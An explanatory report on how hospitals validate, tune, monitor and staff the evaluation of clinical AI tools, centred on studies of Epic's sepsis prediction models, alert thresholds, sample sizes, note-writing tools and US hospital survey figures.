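# Staff and Training for Evaluating AI in Health Systems

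## Why must a hospital check an AI tool that its maker has already tested?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model to inform or carry out part of patient care. Predictive AI gives a patient a score or a category. It includes risk scores in the electronic health record, which estimate a patient's chance of events such as sepsis or readmission, and image readers, which mark suspected findings on scans. Generative AI produces text or images. It includes note-writing tools, which turn a recorded visit or a long chart into draft text. Hospitals get these tools from the company that sells them their record system or from other firms, and a few hospitals build their own.

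A developer normally tests a tool before selling it, but on patients it chose. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. In local validation, the hospital tests the tool on its own patients, data and workflow before relying on it. A tool can do well in an external validation elsewhere but badly in the hospital that bought it. Bias evaluation means checking whether the tool errs more often, or differently, for some groups of patients. Monitoring means repeating these checks after the tool goes live, because its performance can drift as patients, practice, data or software change.

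Most of this checking relies on a few numbers. In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses 1,000 patients and alerts staff whenever it estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 50% or more.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Developed sepsis | Observed rate | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 2% | No |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% | No |
| 50% | 100 | 24 | 24% | Yes |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | |

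Sensitivity is the share of true cases that set off an alert, here 24 of 50, or 48%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 100, or 24%. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. This tool is well calibrated for low-risk patients but not for high-risk patients, where it predicts a 50% risk but only 24% fall ill. If the hospital lowers the alert line to 10%, sensitivity rises to 68%, but staff get 200 alerts, of which only 17% are correct.

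Published studies usually report another figure first, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the score at which the hospital sets the tool to alert, so a ward cannot use it to estimate how many alerts it will get.

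### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of a tool that did worse in use than in its maker's tests is a sepsis score. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early antibiotics and fluids save lives. Epic Systems, whose record software 56% of US hospitals and health systems then used, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals turned it on. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that weights facts in the patient's record to produce a score from 0 to 100.

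*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with what happened to 27,697 University of Michigan patients over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the septic patients, a sensitivity of 33%. Yet it flagged 6,971 hospitalised patients, 18% of the total, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. Only 183 of the septic patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so for most of the rest, clinicians had already acted on what the alert told them.

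Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was largely over how to define sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh objected that billing codes are imprecise and that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians have recognised, at the time they recognise it, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong.

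A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), quantified that objection. It used 77,582 hospitalisations and changed only which predictions counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when every score up to discharge counted, and 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis did. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers also excluded every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the septic stays, such orders came before the patient formally met the criteria. This problem is called label leakage, in which the model's apparent accuracy comes from traces of the clinician's own suspicion. A developer could therefore report an AUROC of 0.87 in good faith for a model that performs at 0.47 when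 a hospital uses it.

Michigan is a single referral centre with very sick patients, so a bad result there might have been unique to it. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, therefore looked at nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that it might be most useful in hospitals with less acutely ill patients.

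*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled these hospitals with other validations, covering 922,754 patients or encounters in all, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Its index of heterogeneity was 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the spread between sites, and the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital will get. The review found a smaller drop for Epic's readmission model, from the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site to a pooled AUROC of 0.70. A buyer cannot know beforehand whether a tool will perform much worse than its developer reported.

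### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

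*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the new version on its own past patients. The old version ran silently alongside and had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one beat it at every site. Most of the leakage was gone too. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, but performance continued to differ between hospitals.

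| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score | Septic patients without a usable early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Those positive predictive values count an alert as correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case. The study did not measure whether patients did better. It also doesn't show how the new version performs without local tuning, because no site tried that.

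Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based system of nine hospitals, tested the new version in a silent trial, running it on live data while hiding the output from staff. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the model on 198,494 encounters using three definitions of sepsis in official or research use. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition the hospital system had used to train the model, 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting definition and 0.85 under the federal surveillance definition. Depending on the definition, the number of septic encounters ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

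Epic itself now recommends local checks. Its spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the studies in the meta-analysis had largely tested first-generation models, and that local validation and customisation are consistent with the company's guidance to customers. But Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them.

### Why results change from one hospital to the next

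Differences between patients explain much of why a model's accuracy varies. People in intensive care already have abnormal vital signs and struggling organs for other reasons, so a septic patient stands out less. At Mass General Brigham, the new model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The mix of patients also raises or lowers the overall figure. About 68% of the encounters there were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank most of those below a septic patient. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, so a hospital that quotes the overall figure to its ward nurses will mislead them.

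A tool's positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the invented tool above is moved, unchanged, to a hospital with half as much sepsis, 25 cases per 1,000 patients, and keeps the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis. It now gives 12 correct alerts and 78 wrong ones, so its positive predictive value drops from 24% to 13%.

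Hospitals also differ in their data. A model can use a laboratory result only once it is in the record, and some hospitals draw blood and run tests faster than others. Epic advises against relying on the new model in a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. At Michigan, this rule left 30% of septic patients without a reliable score before sepsis set in, compared with 10% at Emory. Billing habits and the local names of laboratory tests or nursing observations also vary, so staff at Mass General Brigham had to map each input to its local equivalent before training the model.

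Alert thresholds also do not transfer from one hospital to another. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 for the first version of its sepsis model, and a hospital committee at Michigan chose 6. For the second version, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have faced more alerts if they had used Michigan's. It is easy to make this mistake because the scores look like percentages, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital can learn what a score means only by comparing scores with outcomes among its own patients.

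Even an accurate score can help patients only if somebody acts on it. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, linked another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, to its emergency call system so that a high score automatically called the rapid response team. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reported 18% lower mortality. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result as an association. Rapid response calls also increased. If the benefit is real, it comes from the score and the team together, so a hospital that only displays the score in the chart has no reason to expect it.

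Staff responses to alerts can also distort the measurement. An alert may prompt a clinician to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the research definition of sepsis, so a patient may be counted as having sepsis partly because of the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates at the four systems stayed close to historical levels after the switch. A silent trial avoids this problem because staff do not see the alerts, which is a good reason to run one first.

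These conditions also change over time within a single hospital. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts spiked across 24 US hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Week-by-week checks at Mass General Brigham showed no drift, but they covered less than six months of 2024.

Bias is hard to evaluate in groups with few cases. The four-system study found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by each group's rate of sepsis. But at Mass General Brigham, the "multiracial or other" category had only 36 septic encounters under the research definition, too few for a precise estimate. A small hospital will have the same problem even with groups that make up a much larger share of its patients.

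### What a regulator's clearance covers

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a tool as a medical device, it judges the maker's evidence for a stated use but does not test the tool on each buyer's patients. Many tools never go through this review, because a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The exemption covers software that analyses no images or physiological signals and lets clinicians review the basis of its advice for themselves, such as drug-interaction warnings and lists of treatment options. Software that reads images is still a device, and so are time-critical alarms, which include sepsis alerts according to the training provider CITI Program. Oversight can also depend on how far ahead a tool predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software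 that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as smoking history and blood pressure, but it does oversee the same software if the forecast is for the next 24 hours.

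## What work does an evaluation take, and who has to do it?

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert has to do several separate jobs before it can rely on the tool, and few people can do them all. The work starts before anyone opens the data and ends when the hospital switches the alert off. After a bad result, the team often has to go back a step or two.

### Deciding what the alert is for

An evaluation starts with a page of plain text that states who will get the tool's alert, what that person should do and how soon, and which harm the hospital wants to prevent. A practising clinician has to supply most of this. A clinical informatician, a specialist in the information systems used in care, adds what the record system can and cannot do. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) also calls for a risk plan that lists the ways the tool could hurt a patient, how severe and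 likely each one is, and what the hospital will do about it.

A team that skips this page cannot tell which accuracy figure matters. Wong and colleagues reported 21 to 35 alerts per case for Epic's second sepsis model, but the number falls to between 4 and 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts. The lower figure may be tolerable for a nurse who keeps a watchlist, but the higher one applies to a doctor who has to come to the bedside at every alert.

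### Extracting and labelling the data

Next, a data engineer builds a table in which each row holds one score for one patient at one moment, joined to that patient's vital signs, test results, orders and outcome. These tables get large. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a study of sepsis alerts at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, used more than 1.8 million time-stamped observations from 85,160 encounters.

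Timing causes most of the trouble. A blood result has separate times for when a nurse drew the sample, when the laboratory ran it and when the result reached the record. If the engineer uses the time of the draw, the test gives the model information it would not yet have had on the ward, and the accuracy figure comes out too high. Gaps in the scores can also cause errors, because an engineer who misses them may treat a patient the tool never scored as one it scored as safe. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested Epic's second model at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston and left out 82 stays because the tool produced no score for more than two hours after admission.

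The team then has to write a rule for deciding which patients had sepsis, because no single field in the record shows this. Wong and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both used the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. But the four-system study measured organ failure with the full SOFA score, which uses laboratory results, while the Tufts study used qSOFA, a short bedside version. Two teams can therefore report results for "Sepsis-3" that cover somewhat different patients.

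A clinician has to check the rule against real charts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that automated rules don't always match a physician's reading of the record. Their rule required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out every patient with sepsis whom nobody treated. An alert could help those patients most, but the test doesn't count finding them as a success or missing them as a failure. To find them, a clinician has to read charts that the rule marked as free of sepsis.

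AI tools that read images can need even more of this labour, because specialists may have to look at every image. *Clinical AI Curriculum* (Deng, Ruta and colleagues, 2024) describes an NHS project to validate a tool that reads lymph node samples. The project used more than 1,000 digitised slides, and specialist breast pathologists had to establish the right answers.

### Testing on past patients

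With labelled data, a data scientist can compare the tool's scores with actual outcomes and report the AUROC, sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration. The computing is quick, but deciding how to analyse the data requires a statistician. The Tufts researchers, for example, analysed the same 31,951 stays in two ways.

| | Counted by stay | Counted by score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
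| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

To count by stay, the researchers took each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This method ignores false alarms that septic patients set off before those eight hours. It also favours the tool because patients without sepsis had little time to set off false alarms. They stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. To count by score, the researchers took each patient's highest recent score every hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

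Both counts are valid. A hospital should count by stay to learn whether the tool ever warns about a septic patient, and by score to learn whether its nurses will tolerate the alerts. But clinical studies usually count by stay, so a team without a statistician will probably do the same, report 0.86 and fail to anticipate the nurses' complaints.

### Choosing the alert threshold

The invented tool from the previous section assessed 1,000 patients, 50 of whom developed sepsis. Lowering its alert threshold from a predicted risk of 50% to 10% finds ten more cases and adds 90 false alerts. Someone has to judge whether treating one patient earlier justifies nine unnecessary assessments. The answer depends on how long an assessment takes, how much harm an hour's delay does, and how many patients would get antibiotics they did not need. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical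 prediction models (part 3)*, advise researchers to choose thresholds with clinical experts and patient groups.

Once the clinicians have said how many false alerts they would accept for one true alert, the statistician can work out the net benefit of each line. One simple version divides the false alerts by that number and subtracts the result from the true alerts. If the clinicians would accept nine, the two lines tie at about 15.6 (24 − 76/9 for the higher line and 34 − 166/9 for the lower). If they would accept 20, the lower line has the higher net benefit, at 25.7 against 20.2. If they would accept only five, the higher line does better, at 8.8 against 0.8.

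Limited staff time can reverse that result. Suppose the response team can assess only 120 of these patients. At the higher threshold, it gets 100 alerts and reaches all 24 septic patients among them. At the lower, more sensitive threshold, it gets 200 alerts, of which 17% are correct. If it responds in the order they arrive, it reaches only about 20 septic patients. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* shows mathematically that a threshold based on predictions alone is not the best one when capacity is limited, although working alert systems often use one.

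Whoever sets the alert threshold should record it in writing, with the reasons for it and the number of alerts to expect per shift. A hospital with nobody to do this work will tend to keep the vendor's starting threshold. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of its second model, well above the 14 at which Michigan's tuned version caught 60% of cases.

### Checking patient groups

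In the bias evaluation at Tufts, at a threshold of 25, the tool caught 35% of septic patients under 34 and 67% of those over 69. It also flagged about a third of the older patients who never developed sepsis, but fewer than 1% of the younger ones. The AUROC alone would not show that the tool missed more of the younger septic patients, because it was higher for the younger group (0.87 versus 0.75). A data scientist can produce these numbers, but a clinician has to judge whether missing two-thirds of young septic patients is acceptable, given how rare and how ill they were.

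Only 77 of the 4,015 stays by Black patients in the Tufts data involved sepsis. The tool caught 60% of those 77. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below 50% or above 70%.

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) had the same problem with far more data. It searched more than 250,000 critical-care admissions for groups in which two equally accurate models disagreed about who was at risk. There were enough heart patients overall to give a firm result. A narrower group, defined by age as well as heart disease, showed a large disagreement, but the estimate was too uncertain to act on. An untrained analyst who tests 20 groups and reports the most alarming result will often report one that arose by chance.

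### How many patients a test needs

A statistician can work out beforehand whether a hospital has enough patients. For sensitivity, the usual tool is Buderer's formula, which *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* sets out:

cases needed = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / L²

S is the sensitivity the team expects, L is the margin of error it will accept on either side, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. To estimate a sensitivity near 80% to within 5 points, the hospital needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 patients with sepsis. If 2% of admitted patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to collect data on about 12,300 admissions.

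| Aim | Cases | Admissions | Time at 50,000 admissions a year | Time at 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, within 5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 3 months | 12 years |
| All patients, within 10 points | 62 | 3,100 | 3 weeks | 3 years |
| A group with a tenth of patients, within 5 points | 246 | 123,000 | 2.5 years | 123 years |
| The same group, within 10 points | 62 | 31,000 | 7 months | 31 years |

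Doubling the margin of error cuts the work to a quarter, but a measured sensitivity of 80% could then mean that the tool misses anywhere from one to three septic patients in ten. The last two rows also assume that sepsis is as common in the group as in everyone else. At Tufts it occurred in 1.9% of stays by Black patients and 3.9% of stays by white patients, so evaluating the tool for one group can require many more admissions than the group's share of the population suggests.

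The small hospital cannot solve this problem by hiring. A statistician could usefully tell it that it has too little data, but could not provide data from more patients. Old records are of limited help, because treatment and record-keeping a decade ago differed from today's.

Some measures require even more patients than sensitivity does. Riley and colleagues worked through the example of a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorated. They needed 347 patients to estimate its AUROC well, but 949, including 408 who deteriorated, to estimate how well its predicted risks were calibrated. An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve.

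To show what happens when a study is too small, they also simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, using a model built to be perfectly calibrated. Among patients to whom the model gave a risk below 5%, estimates of the real rate were near zero in some studies and near 30% in others. A hospital that ran one such study could reject a good tool or approve a bad one. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) extends these methods to tools that act at a threshold, such as alerts.

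### The silent trial and the test on the ward

A tool that performs well on past patients can fail on live data. *The silent trial* describes a model that reads images of infants' kidneys to predict a blockage. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91. The repair required people to read the images, trace the files and retrain the model.

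A silent trial should produce a report on accuracy, missing data and alert volume, and a list of faults to fix. NHS organisations can also use the results in their safety documents. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a chest X-ray tool that ran with its output hidden from radiologists. The team used the results to configure the tool and prepare its safety case under DCB0160, the NHS clinical risk standard for organisations that put health software into use.

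Many silent trials report little beyond technical performance. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the tool's output against what clinicians found in the patients. The review also found little about how staff would use the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that no formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial, so a hospital without experienced staff has no standard procedure to follow.

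Replacing an old alert also makes evaluation harder. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both Epic models silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

A silent trial hides alerts from staff, so it cannot show how staff will respond to them. The hospital also needs a human-factors specialist, who studies how people use equipment and what mistakes they make. The specialist watches nurses and doctors handle test alerts, then decides who receives the alerts, how they are worded and how staff can dismiss them. Angus, Khera and colleagues report in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting.

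Muting alerts shows why this specialist and the data scientist have to work together. Alerts are frequent just after admission, so many hospitals let staff silence a patient's alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts, and they recommend muting. At Tufts, though, a simulated eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, silenced alerts that would have come closer to its onset. The Tufts hospitals used the model without local tuning, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a hospital that adds muting after validating the model has not tested the version its staff use.

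### Going live, monitoring and switching off

When the tool goes live, the hospital needs trained users, a procedure for reporting problems and a named person who can turn the tool off. Joyce and colleagues recommend two owners, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the tool. A vendor's product still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give that job to someone in IT. That person may keep the software running without being able to tell whether its predictions are good.

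Safety staff add a way to mark incident reports that involve AI. They can't rely on patients to report problems, because most patients don't know the tool exists. Legal staff make sure the contract requires the vendor to announce changes to the model. If nobody does these jobs, an update can change how the tool behaves, and the hospital will find out only if its nurses notice.

Monitoring produces regular figures with limits set in advance, so staff know when to investigate. When an outcome arrives too late to be useful, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier substitute, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

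A harder problem is that a correct alert can look false if staff act on it and prevent the illness. Suppose staff respond so well to the invented tool, at its 50% line, that half of the 24 patients it correctly flags never develop sepsis. Only 12 of its 100 alerts now look correct, so its positive predictive value appears to drop from 24% to 12%, and its sensitivity from 48% to 32%, although the tool is as good as before. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, produced the same effect in simulations and warn that it could lead a hospital to abandon an effective tool.

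They propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (change in the outcome rate caused by the tool / share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the tool cut the outcome rate by 12 per 1,000, or 1.2 points, and 10% of patients had an alert, so the correction adds 12 points and restores the 24%. Estimating the 1.2 points means working out how much the extra treatment helped, which takes a statistician trained in causal inference. The estimate also assumes that the analysis includes every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and no one can test that assumption. And the method handles only one prediction per patient or stay, while Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

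Withholding the alert from randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but this becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the tool. The cultures and antibiotics that alerts prompt can push the figures up, so the figures on a dashboard might look steady only because two errors cancel out.

The hospital will eventually have to retire the tool. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one. Joyce and colleagues want the hospital to decide before the tool goes live what would make it pause the tool and how staff will work without it. If the hospital has no such plan and the person responsible for the tool has moved to another job, the alert keeps firing. It is unclear how often this happens. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, found little direct evidence on how organisations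 monitor, adapt or retire their models.

### Who does what

| Role | Main work | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Practising clinician | Defines the use, checks labels against charts, weighs errors, judges the alert on the ward | The test measures the wrong disease or the wrong harm |
| Clinical informatician | Fits the tool to the record system and to clinical routine, translates between clinicians and technical staff | Alerts reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong moment |
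| Data engineer | Extracts scores, results and times, keeps the live data feed working | Missing or mistimed data distort every later figure |
| Data scientist | Runs the tool on past and live data, tunes it, builds the monitoring | The hospital relies on the vendor's figures |
| Statistician | Sets the sample size, chooses the method, states the uncertainty | The team mistakes chance for a finding, or the reverse |
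| Human-factors specialist | Watches staff use the tool, designs the alert and the response | Staff ignore an accurate alert or trust a wrong one |
| Safety and legal staff | Run the risk plan and incident reports, check regulation and contracts | Harm goes unrecorded and nobody has to act on it |

One person can hold several of these roles, and may have to in a small hospital. Job titles vary by country. The NHS teams that Deng and colleagues describe include medical physicists and health economists.

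Technical staff can learn much about medicine on the job, but some judgements need a person who treats these patients. Among the alerts at Tufts that came before sepsis, the median lead time was two hours. Only someone who works on the ward knows whether two hours is enough to change anything, or whether the nurse was already worried about the patient. A clinician will also notice that some of the "missed" patients were dying and had chosen comfort care, so an alert would not have helped them. Clinicians are also well placed to spot inputs that cause label leakage, such as an order for a lactate test.

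Joyce and colleagues say that the people who oversee a tool should, if possible, be different from those who deploy it. The deployment team tests the tool, writes the risk and monitoring plans, and submits them. A separate team reviews the plans, asks for more or proposes changes, and reports to the hospital's AI governance body.

The case for separating evaluators from the project team holds even when the team is honest. An evaluation involves many defensible choices, and at Tufts one of them changed the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.86. People who have spent a year on a project and promised results to their managers will tend to judge the more favorable choice reasonable each time. A reviewer who took no part in the project can ask for the result under the alternative.

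The drawback of separating reviewers from the people whose work they review is that both groups must understand the subject. A hospital with one data scientist must either let that person approve their own work or give the review to people who can't understand it.

### What generative AI adds

All of this assumes that a patient either developed sepsis or did not. A note-writing tool can't be checked that way, because two good doctors would write different notes about the same visit. A draft can differ from both notes and be fine, or resemble both and still omit an important symptom. The particular risks that Joyce and colleagues name are invented content, varying output and a confident tone that encourages too much trust. Users decide what to ask of a general-purpose tool, so the deployment team has to define a range of uses and test across all of it.

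Clinicians therefore have to do the measuring themselves, by agreeing on what counts as a serious error and then reading and scoring drafts. Suppose two clinicians each compare the same 300 draft notes with recordings of the visits. At ten minutes a note, this takes them 100 hours in total. Each lists 60 notes that leave out something important, but only 30 notes are on both lists.

The two clinicians agree on 240 of the 300 notes, or 80%, but two people who each marked a fifth of the notes at random would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is (80 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third clinician then spends ten hours on the 60 disputed notes. Depending on that clinician's decisions, the omission rate is anywhere from 10% to 30%. A clearer scoring guide and a practice round would probably narrow the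 range, but would also take more clinician time.

Detecting rare errors requires reading even more notes. If none of the 300 notes contains a dangerous mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A health system that produces 10,000 notes a week could still be filing up to 100 dangerous ones each week.

The same tool may also give different answers to the same question. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured this in language-model agents that choose clinical actions, using 16 short written cases and ten repeated runs, to separate bias from noise. If the decision changes when an evaluator changes only the patient's race, the evaluator has to know how often it changes on identical cases before attributing the difference to bias.

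In an earlier version with four cases, the estimate of this background rate was 13.6%, and two of the six possible actions seemed never to vary. With 16 cases, the estimate was 8.7%, and the actions ranked quite differently. Even 16 may be too few, because the estimate was still changing as the researchers added cases. A hospital that tests a chatbot on a handful of examples will learn very little about its fairness.

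Some of this work has to be repeated each time the product is updated. *Beyond Time Saved*, a review of how researchers evaluate AI note-writing tools, lists repeated product changes during deployment as a feature of these tools. When a vendor updates a sepsis model, the data scientist can run the new version on stored patient records and compare the results with outcomes already on file, with little need for clinicians. With a note-writing tool, the 300 recordings can be reused, but somebody has to read every new draft. Two updates a year would raise the 110 hours in the example to 220.

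Hospitals often rely on the doctor who signs each note to catch the errors. Joyce and colleagues caution that people who review AI output tend to accept it too readily, so the hospital has to test the reviewers as well. It can plant known errors in a sample of drafts and count how many the doctors correct, which takes more clinician hours.

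## How large is the gap between the AI in use and the people able to check it?

In 2024, about seven in ten US hospitals used predictive AI. Slightly under half of those hospitals said they had tested most of their models for both accuracy and bias and had kept monitoring them. The country has about 4,400 acute care hospitals and perhaps 2,500 to 3,000 physicians certified in clinical informatics, the closest qualification to one in evaluating AI. The testing and physician figures need careful interpretation because hospitals reported on their own testing and the certified physicians trained for a broader job than evaluating AI.

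### What the US surveys found

Most of what is known about how hospitals nationwide check AI comes from one questionnaire, the information technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey. The association sends it to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. In 2023, 2,547 non-federal acute care hospitals (58%) replied, and in 2024, 2,253 (51%) did. Analysts give more weight to replies from the kinds of hospital that tend not to answer, based on size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences. If hospitals with a working AI committee are more willing to answer questions about AI, the results will overstate how much checking hospitals do.

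Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues analysed the 2023 replies from 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 44% for bias, using data from their own hospital or health system. Nearly four in five of the hospitals with predictive models had some from the company that supplied their record system, and 24% had models only from that company (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

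*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the next year's survey, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using it, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Comparing the two studies could suggest that bias evaluation rose from 44% to 74% in a year.

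Most of that difference comes from how the two teams counted. The association asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated, with the options all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The brief's headline figures include every hospital that had evaluated any model, while Nong's figures roughly match the share that had evaluated all or most. A hospital that had tested one of its ten models for bias is in the 74% but not in the 57% that had tested most.

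| Evaluated on local data | 2023, all or most models | 2023, some or few | 2024, all or most | 2024, some or few | 2024, don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after going live | not asked | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Bias evaluation rose by 13 points on the stricter measure and by one point on the looser one. The most likely explanation is that hospitals that already checked some of their models began checking more of them, while few hospitals began checking for the first time.

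In 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for bias, although the association had asked for the best-informed person to respond. Chang and colleagues appear to keep these replies in the total. If so, only about 5% of hospitals said they had evaluated none of their models for bias, and about 3% said so for accuracy. If all the hospitals that didn't know had evaluated most of their models for bias, the share that had done so would be 78% instead of 57%. But a bias evaluation that the chief information officer has never heard of probably did not happen or did not change anything.

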